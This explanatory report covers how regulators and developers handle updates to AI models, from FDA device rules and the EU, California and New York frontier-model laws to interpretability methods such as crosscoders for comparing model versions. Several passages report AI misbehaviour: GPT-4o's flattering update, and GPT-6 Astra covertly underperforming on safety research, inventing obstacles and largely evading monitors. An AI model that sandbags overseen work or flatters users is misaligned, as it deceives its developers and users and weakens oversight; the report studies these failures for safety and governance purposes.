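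Innolitics has strongly advocated this exchange since 2024, and it would make products cheaper for its clients to launch. Its argument has some force for devices built on a supplier's model, because premarket results describe a version that may soon be replaced. Lenz is more sceptical that the FDA will follow through. She writes that earlier guidance on benefits and risks already allowed postmarket data to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. The exchange also depends on good monitoring, and there is little sign of that in the public records for existing AI devices.

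### A file from the model developer

The FDA's existing master file programme lets a company give the agency confidential information for use in reviewing another company's product. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares it to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company. The FDA is considering a version for foundation models. A model developer could voluntarily submit a file, and device makers could refer to it in their own submissions with the developer's permission.

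Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, benchmark results and safety measures, and include commitments about updates.

The file would help FDA reviewers more than device makers, who might never see the contents. The developer would also have to revise it for each new version of the model to keep it current. The commitments about updates are probably the most useful part for a manufacturer, because they could include a promise to give notice of changes. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and it has asked what would make a voluntary file useful.

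Architecture is the item on that list closest to evidence about a model's internals, but it doesn't show what the model learned. The FDA gives the items as examples, so a developer could presumably add a comparison of two versions' activations or features. Nothing in the law firms' summaries suggests that the FDA has asked for one.

### Who should be responsible for an update?

RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, says the FDA received more than 500 comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. These groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The diagnostic assistant, though, involves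 two such companies. The supplier knows what it changed, but only the device maker can test how the change affects the finished product.

The FDA's approach makes the device maker responsible for testing. The UK's MHRA has held a similar position since 2023, when it said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device unless its developer adapts it or promotes it for a medical purpose. If the developer does neither, the device maker would normally be the one to deal with the regulator in either country.

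Device makers have generally resisted new duties. In the consultation on monitoring that the FDA opened in September 2025, patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies asked the agency to use its existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. The lobby group AdvaMed had already said that the FDA's current powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The CTA (2025) asked the agency to clarify what it expects of devices that use a third party's foundation model.

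Device makers benefit from long notice of updates and from old versions that stay available for years, but model suppliers have to pay to keep those versions running. The Chamber represents both groups, so its comments may not reflect what either would ask for alone.

Some of the 500 comments may ask for evidence about what changed inside a model, but the main disagreements are about risk categories, testing, monitoring and responsibility. When a supplier releases a new version of its model, a device maker would have good reason to want a comparison of the two versions' internals, which could at least help it decide what to test first. The supplier has the weights needed for that comparison, but device law places the duties on the device maker.

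## What must a developer do now when a frontier model is updated?

The company that supplies the model inside a medical device has few duties under device law, but it increasingly has duties as a model developer. The EU and California regulate the developers of the largest models, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and the leading American developers have also made voluntary commitments. Under these rules, developers have to reassess some updates and report on them. They don't need a regulator's approval before release, and no regulator agrees tests and pass marks with them in advance, whereas the FDA does this with device manufacturers through a PCCP. They also don't have to compare the internals of two versions.

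### When an updated model is still the same model

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems such as medical devices. A model normally counts as general-purpose under the European Commission's guidelines for model providers (2025) if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic computer calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

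Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those with the most advanced capabilities, have additional duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

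According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these rules require a model's provider to send documentation to companies that build products on the model, without waiting for a request, and to keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, input and output formats, technical integration and training data, so the maker of a diagnostic assistant would learn about some changes officially. But the Commission's list does not include a comparison with the previous version or notice before the old one disappears, which are probably what a device maker needs most.

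When the original developer updates a model, the Commission treats it as the same model. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the initial training that gives the model its general abilities, and to include everything the developer does to the model afterward, before or after release. Fine-tuning a model and renaming it therefore doesn't end the developer's existing duties. A new pre-training run does start a new model, with its own documentation.

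A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

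The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level today. A software company that fine-tunes a frontier model on medical records would normally fall far below it. If the company fine-tunes the model through the developer's own service, the Commission may even treat the developer as the modifier, because control of the weights is an important factor.

Compute is easy to check, but like the size of a change in weights, it is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. The Commission's broader test of "significant change" could cover a modification that uses little compute but has serious effects. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and most companies will probably look only at the amount of compute.

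### What triggers a new safety report in the EU

A provider of a model with systemic risk can show that it complies with the Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or by another method that the Commission finds adequate. Under the code's safety chapter, each signatory writes a general framework for managing risk and a Model Report for each model, and gives both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

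In the Model Report, the developer describes the model and its versions, and justifies its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over a model. The developer reports all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

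The developer also has to identify the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and outline how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. This is a little like the description of modifications in a PCCP, but the developer doesn't have to list each change or attach a test to it, and the AI Office doesn't authorise the plan.

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The code gives several examples:

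- one of the conditions the developer identified in advance has occurred
- the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- people are using the model in materially different ways
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new findings suggest that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate

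If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must then give the AI Office access to the report within five business days of approving it internally. A developer can therefore release a new version before anyone at the AI Office has read about it. The developer can take up to 15 more business days if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

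For smaller updates, it matters how the developer would notice that its justification had failed. The code requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be fully automated, at points that the developer chooses and explains in its framework, such as after a certain amount of additional training, at a new stage of development or when a new group of users gets access. A worrying result should lead to a broader assessment, but these tests could miss an unexpected new ability, just as the agreed tests could in the FDA's patient monitor example.

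A developer must also fully reassess its most capable models and produce a new report at least every six months, which limits how long small changes can accumulate. The developer can skip this if a model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

Each updated report needs a changelog, with a version number and a date, that records how and why the report changed, not what changed in the model. The developer describes differences between model versions elsewhere in the report, mainly in terms of risks and safeguards. The developer must also keep detailed records of its evaluations, safeguards and the model's architecture for at least ten years after release, in case the AI Office asks for them.

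### A rule like substantial equivalence

Some models qualify for lighter treatment under a rule that resembles the FDA's comparison of a new device with a predicate device. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk by comparing it with a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and must know of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, because a more capable model can be more dangerous.

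If a model qualifies for every risk, its developer doesn't have to send new reports every six months, hire independent evaluators or publish a summary. The reference model must have had a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. This requirement prevents a developer from using each exempt version as the reference for the next in a long chain. It is a sensible protection against bio-creep, although the term doesn't appear in the code.

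The condition about known differences is weaker, because a developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences. The "no significant harm" rule for trials has the same fault. The code requires a wider safety margin when information is missing, but doesn't specify how wide.

### What the code requires from inside the model

The code neither requires nor excludes internal comparisons. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, human uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people do something) and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They don't include interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, or model diffing. The list is illustrative, so a developer could add either.

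The code's rules on access provide the clearest opportunity for internal comparisons. Evaluation teams, including independent ones, should have access to activations and gradients (measures of how small changes inside the model would affect its output) "as appropriate". An outside evaluator with this access to both versions could compare them. But the developer may argue that access to the current version's outputs is adequate, or that deeper access would make the model easier to steal, a risk the code allows it to consider.

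Two other provisions could become important if internal methods improve. Signatories must use evaluations that are at least state of the art, so a method that clearly outperformed behavioural tests could become expected without an amendment to the code. A material improvement in evaluation methods is also a ground for updating a Model Report, so a breakthrough in model diffing might oblige a developer to reassess a model whose weights had not changed. These are possible readings of the text and do not describe existing practice.

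The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

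It may be hard for the AI Office to judge the reports it receives. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes the considerable discretion developers have over how they evaluate and document biological risks. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, so their results are hard to compare. The office may find it easier to compare two versions of one developer's model, but only if the developer ran the same tests on both.

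GovAI also found that evaluations less consistently address trusted access programmes, which give selected customers different access to a model. Such a programme can change a model's risks without changing its weights, so comparing weights or activations would not reveal the change in risk.

### California and New York let developers define a substantial change

An update can bring a model under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, for the first time. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and this total includes fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on updates, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

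California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Smaller developers' reports mainly describe the product. They must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company.

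Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model. They don't have to compare the updated version with the previous one.

Large developers also decide what counts as a substantial modification. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how it makes that decision. It can change its test by revising the framework and publishing the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

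This differs from device law, where the regulation sets the standard and the manufacturer only applies it. A fixed definition might soon become outdated, which is a fair argument for leaving the definition to developers. But they have a reason to set a high threshold, because an update below it needs no report. A developer can redact trade secrets and security information from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years.

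Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could cover a new version that is released to the public much later or never.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaces most of the earlier text with rules modelled on California's, so the two states' laws are now very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act requires a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The law does not cover companies that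 only use or build products on other developers' models, so the maker of the diagnostic assistant would not have to report.

In New York, as in California, the developer explains in its framework when a modification is substantial, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will also be able to make rules. If that power extends to defining a substantial modification, developers would have less discretion in New York than in California.

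Summaries of the law differ on penalties. Morrison Foerster gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, while BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state ended up requiring independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

### Voluntary commitments and company frameworks

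Independent audits are instead part of a voluntary agreement with the federal government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, signed on 29 September 2026, developers made safety commitments to President Trump. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

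The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The audits also aren't tied to particular updates. An auditor could still check whether a company follows its own rules for deciding when an update needs a new assessment, which would fill a gap in the state laws.

Those rules come from the companies' safety frameworks. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (which combines computing power with improvements in training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In 2026, Anthropic shifted the emphasis to regular Risk Reports that cover its models together.

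In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By September 2025, it had replaced these numbers with a general commitment to reassess later versions of a model that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The new commitment is more flexible, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the company had missed an assessment.

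The time limits matter when updates are frequent and small. If a developer released an update every month and each one raised effective compute by 20%, the total increase would not reach fourfold until the eighth update, or sixfold until the tenth. Anthropic's six-month limit and Google DeepMind's three-month limit would both have required an assessment sooner. Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one, as Anthropic did, also keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed.

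OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers each new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if those changes mean that earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Evidence | Main reader | Consequence |
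|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The safety justification is materially undermined, or six months pass for the most capable models | Risk assessment, test results and safeguards | AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Basic facts, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments from large developers | The public | Civil penalties |
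| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new or substantially modified model | Similar to California's | The public | Civil penalties |
| White House accord | No update trigger in the announced deadlines | Outside audits and internal controls | The company and its auditor | Voluntary |
| Company frameworks | Greater capability, elapsed time or a change in deployment, depending on the company | Tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The company's leadership | The company may delay or restrict a release |

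The company frameworks and state laws focus on severe harms, such as help with biological weapons. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can meet all these requirements and still release an update that makes its model worse for ordinary users.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

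On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, far too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

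OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training, uses rewards to make highly rated answers more likely, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the new signals had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A PCCP's impact assessment is supposed to identify this kind of interaction.

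The update did well on the measures OpenAI used to decide whether to release it. Offline evaluations, which test a model before the public uses it, looked good. The small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI's researchers had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it, and the testers had not named it as the problem. The company chose to rely on good numbers over a vague impression from experienced people, and later described this as the wrong decision.

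The A/B test was less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used a measure of users' approval to judge the result. A model that learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced much about this update because it expected the effects to be small.

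The EU and California rules were not yet in force, and they might not have stopped the update anyway. Under the EU code, a material change in a model's tendencies can require a new report, but only if it undermines the argument that systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI might have concluded that flattery did not undermine it. In California, the update might have counted as a substantial modification, but the resulting report would have concerned catastrophic risks.

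A PCCP would not necessarily have helped either, because it would have caught the problem only if its acceptance criteria had included one for sycophancy. The quick rollback did more to limit the harm. OpenAI could roll back quickly because it still had the old version and could restore it centrally for everyone.

### Weaker safety research from GPT-6 Astra

A more recent case was harder to notice. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the people who had requested the research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

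OpenAI measured the effect by presenting matched coding tasks as either safety research or research to make models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap, so the tendency was new in the later model.

An ordinary comparison of test scores could easily miss a drop in performance on safety research. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 involve safety research. The old model completes 16% of the safety items and 16% of the rest, so it scores 160. If the new model completes only 10% of the safety items and does equally well on the rest, it scores 157. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 12 items, so a drop of three would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the new model also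 completed four more of the other 950 items, its total would be higher than the old model's.

OpenAI found the gap by varying the framing of the work while keeping the tasks matched. This is a strong design, but someone must first suspect that the framing matters. Here, the staff's observations raised that suspicion. For an update with no such warning, a developer would have to choose among a huge number of possible framings.

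The worse performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these openly. Covert underperformance is harder to count than open refusal because it looks like a lack of ability, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The performance gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

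This kind of change could also affect later updates. If a developer uses a model to build safety tests for its successor and the model does weak work, the tests may miss real problems. The EU code requires developers to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so the AI Office could at least learn where weak work would matter. The code also requires them to reduce the risk that a model deceives evaluators, including by deliberately performing badly. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour suggests that this precaution should cover ordinary work as well as formal evaluations.

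### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers mostly judge their own updates under these rules, so outside reviews are one of the few independent checks on their reasoning. On 20 October 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions).

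METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

That reason for agreeing is a weak basis for judging future updates. If a model is safe mainly because it can't yet do something dangerous, each more capable version weakens the argument, even if the model's tendencies stay the same. The argument would then have to rely more on alignment tests, and METR doubted that they were sensitive enough.

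METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but anyone relying on the public report would have formed too favourable an impression. The transparency reports in California and New York are also public, and California's developers can redact theirs.

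METR can criticise a risk report, but it has no power to stop a release. Its review also came out about three months after the date Anthropic's claim covered. A developer can release several updates in that time, so an outside organisation is unlikely to review each one this thoroughly before it reaches users.

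## How can two versions of a model be compared from the inside?

The rules for frontier models let developers decide whether to compare the internals of two versions. Developers can subtract one version's weights from the other's, or train a separate network on activations from both. Every method needs the old version as well as the new one. The more complex methods give results that are easier to read, but they can make a feature look new when the old version already had it.

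### Differences in weights

The simplest method subtracts each weight in the old version from the weight in the same position in the new one. The versions must have the same architecture, or the positions don't correspond. The method doesn't run either model, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of test inputs. But a model with ten billion weights produces ten billion differences. An analyst can add up their sizes by layer to see where training changed the model most, but the totals reveal little about what changed.

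Some kinds of fine-tuning produce a more compact difference. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W′ = W + BA

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used this method on a small language model with 960 activations per layer and set the width of the thin matrices to 32. The update to a 960 by 960 weight matrix then has 61,440 adjustable numbers instead of 921,600, and it can change the matrix's output in at most 32 independent directions. The analyst has far fewer directions to examine but still has to find out what each one does.

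An analyst can also average the weights of the two versions and test the resulting model. If it performs much worse than either version, the versions probably work by different mechanisms, according to research that Barez and colleagues discuss. The mechanisms may still differ even if the averaged model performs well.

The size of a change in weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, as the toy alarm showed. Subtracting one version's weights from the other's is therefore probably most useful for checking a developer's account of an update. If a developer says it retrained only the last two layers, the differences in all the other layers should be zero.

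### Average differences in activations

The next method runs both versions on the same text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. The analyst picks a layer, subtracts the old version's activations from the new version's, and averages the result over many tokens. The output is one list of numbers that describes the average direction in which the update moved that layer's activations.

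In the toy alarm, the old version computes a = H + O and b = H − O, and the new one computes a = 0.9H + O and b = 1.2H − O. For any patient, the update changes a by −0.1H and b by +0.2H. If the average H is 0.5, the average difference is (−0.05, 0.10). The oxygen terms cancel out, which correctly indicates that the update affected only the heart-rate terms. But this method misses the change if every patient in the sample has a normal heart rate. A behavioural test would also miss it, while a comparison of the weights would not.

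In a language model, the average difference consists of thousands of numbers. One way to read it is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the difference and lists the words that the difference makes more likely. That step normally turns activations into predictions of the next token. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated method, the Activation Difference Lens, in which an AI agent receives such readings, questions the model and revises its guess about what the fine-tuning taught.

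An average can also hide changes that cancel out. An update might move activations one way on questions about children and the opposite way on questions about adults. The analyst could average the two groups separately, but would first have to think of dividing the questions that way. Manufacturers face the same problem with patient subgroups.

### A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences

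A sparse autoencoder can look for recurring patterns in the differences without a list of groups. Kumar's version takes the difference Δ between the two versions' activations on one token and performs these calculations:

Encoder: f = ReLU(EΔ + c)

Decoder: Δ̂ = Df + b

Loss: ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

The encoder turns the difference into a list of feature activations, f. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then approximates the difference by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of D, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts E, D, c and b to reduce the loss. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty on using many features at once. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

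Kumar tried dictionaries of 3,840 and 30,720 features for the 960 activations. The method outputs a set of directions in which the update moved the model, along with the texts that trigger each one. The toy alarm would need only one feature, which would be active in proportion to the heart rate and point in the direction (−0.1, 0.2).

Subtracting one version's activations from the other's removes what they have in common, which makes small changes easier to find but also discards useful context. If a feature found in the difference concerns refusals, the analyst can't tell from the difference alone whether the old version lacked the concept or merely used it less. The method also requires both versions to have the same number of activations, with the same meaning in each position. That assumption is reasonable after light fine-tuning but not when the new version has a different architecture.

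Barez and colleagues describe two variations. In the first, an analyst trains the autoencoder on the old version alone, then measures how strongly each of its features activates in both versions. This is simple, but the autoencoder may have no feature for something that only the new version represents. In the second, the analyst trains a small correction that makes the old version's layers produce the new version's results. The correction describes how the calculation changed as well as the resulting activations.

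### Crosscoders

A crosscoder keeps both versions' activations and describes them with one list of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic. If x₁ is the old version's activations on a token and x₂ is the new version's, a standard crosscoder works like this:

Encoder: f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + c)

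Old decoder: x̂₁ = D₁f + b₁

New decoder: x̂₂ = D₂f + b₂

Loss: ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + λ × (sum over features of f × (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖))

Each feature has one activation, f, but two directions, d₁ in the old version and d₂ in the new one. The norm ‖d‖ is a direction's length. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the new version, its old direction does not reduce the reconstruction error, so the penalty shrinks that direction toward zero during training.

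The penalty adds the two norms separately, which encourages exclusive features, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. If the new direction has a norm of 1, giving the old direction a norm of 0.1 raises the sum by 10%. If the penalty used the combined length of both directions instead, it would rise by only 0.5%, to √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, and training would do little to remove the old direction.

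After training, the analyst sorts the features by their relative decoder norm, which is the new version's share of the total:

‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

| Old norm | New norm | Relative decoder norm | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 0.98 | Apparently new |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Apparently lost |

Researchers use different formulas and cut-offs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Norms of 0.2 and 1.0 give 0.90 on their scale but 0.83 on the one above. They count a feature as exclusive to the new version if it scores at least 0.9, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.95 on their own scale. A count of "new features" is therefore hard to interpret without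 the formula and the cut-off.

The same idea works for a series of updates. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a crosscoder with a decoder for each of several models, and scores each feature by each model's share of the total norm. A developer could use these scores to see which version a feature first appeared in.

The relative decoder norm ignores direction, so a shared feature may still have changed. Analysts can compare the feature's directions in the two versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, but this check may also miss a change. In the toy alarm, the heart-rate direction changes from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.2). The norms are 1.41 and 1.5, so the relative decoder norm is 0.51, and the cosine similarity is 0.99. An analyst would probably classify heart rate as a shared feature that had hardly changed,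 even though the new alarm gives it 40% less weight.

This happens because the alarm's next step calculates 2a − b, which magnifies that particular small turn. A crosscoder measures the activations at one layer and does not account for how later layers use them. An autoencoder trained on the differences would have had only the heart-rate change to describe.

### Why an apparently new feature may be old

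The feature with norms of 0.02 and 1.1 looks new, but the sparsity penalty can produce those numbers from a concept that both versions represent. Suppose that, whenever the feature has an activation of 1, the concept contributes 0.12 to the old version's activations and 1.2 to the new version's. With λ at 0.2, training chooses the old norm v that minimises

(0.12 − v)² + 0.2v

The penalty takes 0.1 off each norm, reducing the new version's from 1.2 to 1.1 and the old version's from 0.12 to 0.02. The concept was a tenth as strong in the old version, but judging by the norms, it would seem less than a fiftieth as strong. If the old contribution had been 0.1 or less, its norm would have fallen to exactly zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage.

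They also found a problem they call latent decoupling (a "latent" is a feature in one of these dictionaries). Suppose a concept is equally strong in both versions, with a norm of 1 in each. One shared feature would add λ × (1 + 1) to the loss. A pair of features, one exclusive to each version and both active whenever the concept appears, would add λ × (1 + 0) + λ × (0 + 1), which is the same. The reconstruction is equally good too, so training does not favor the shared feature. If training produces the pair instead, the analyst sees one lost concept and one new concept, even though nothing has changed.

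Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both problems. It takes a feature's direction in the new version and asks how well that direction explains the old version's activations. For the old version, it finds the multiplier β₁ that minimises

Σ ‖β₁ f d₂ − x₁‖²

over many tokens. It finds β₂ for the new version in the same way, using x₂, and divides β₁ by β₂. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature really is specific to the new version, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, β₁ is 0.12 / 1.1 and β₂ is 1.2 / 1.1, so the ratio is 0.1, the concept's true relative strength. In the example with the split concept, the ratio is 1.

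In practice, a truly new feature may have a ratio above zero because superposition can make it overlap with the directions of other concepts in the old version. Minder and colleagues therefore compare apparently new features with a sample of shared ones.

They also use the method to identify which problem occurred. If shrinkage removed a concept from the old decoder, the concept should remain in the reconstruction error. If other features took it over, it should appear in the reconstruction. They fit the multipliers to each part separately, and count a feature as truly specific to the new version only if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and 0.5 for the reconstruction. These limits are reasonable but somewhat arbitrary.

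They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version, and most of them failed the test.

BatchTopK training largely fixes this. It has no penalty on norms, so nothing pushes a small but useful old norm toward zero. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the nk feature activations with the highest values of f × (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖) and sets the rest to zero, so an average of k features are active on each input. This also discourages splitting a concept, which would use two of the limited places instead of one. With this method, most of the apparently new features passed the test.

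To check whether these features affected the output, Minder and colleagues added them to the base version's activations and ran the chat version's remaining layers on the result. In the toy alarm, for example, the old activations for the patient with H = 0.5 and O = 0.3 are 0.8 and 0.2. Adding the difference of (−0.05, 0.10) gives 0.75 and 0.30, and the score becomes 1.2, the same as in the new version.

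In Gemma, they measured how much of the gap between the two versions' predictions this closed near the start of an answer. From the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms. The higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-scoring half closed 6%, so the score was a good guide to which features mattered. In the standard crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, but ranking the features by latent scaling did work.

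An analyst who examined every feature in both crosscoders would still have missed much of what made the two versions behave differently. Over full answers, the part of the chat version's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap in behavior than all their features together.

BatchTopK also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now points in a different direction or activates in different circumstances. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating model-exclusive features as hypotheses.

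Exclusive features are also often hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that, in standard crosscoders, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated subjects. They think the cause is competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each version it describes, but adds a penalty of 2 for each. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 2, and an exclusive one has a net benefit of only 1. An exclusive feature therefore has to be useful more often to be included, so it combines several concepts.

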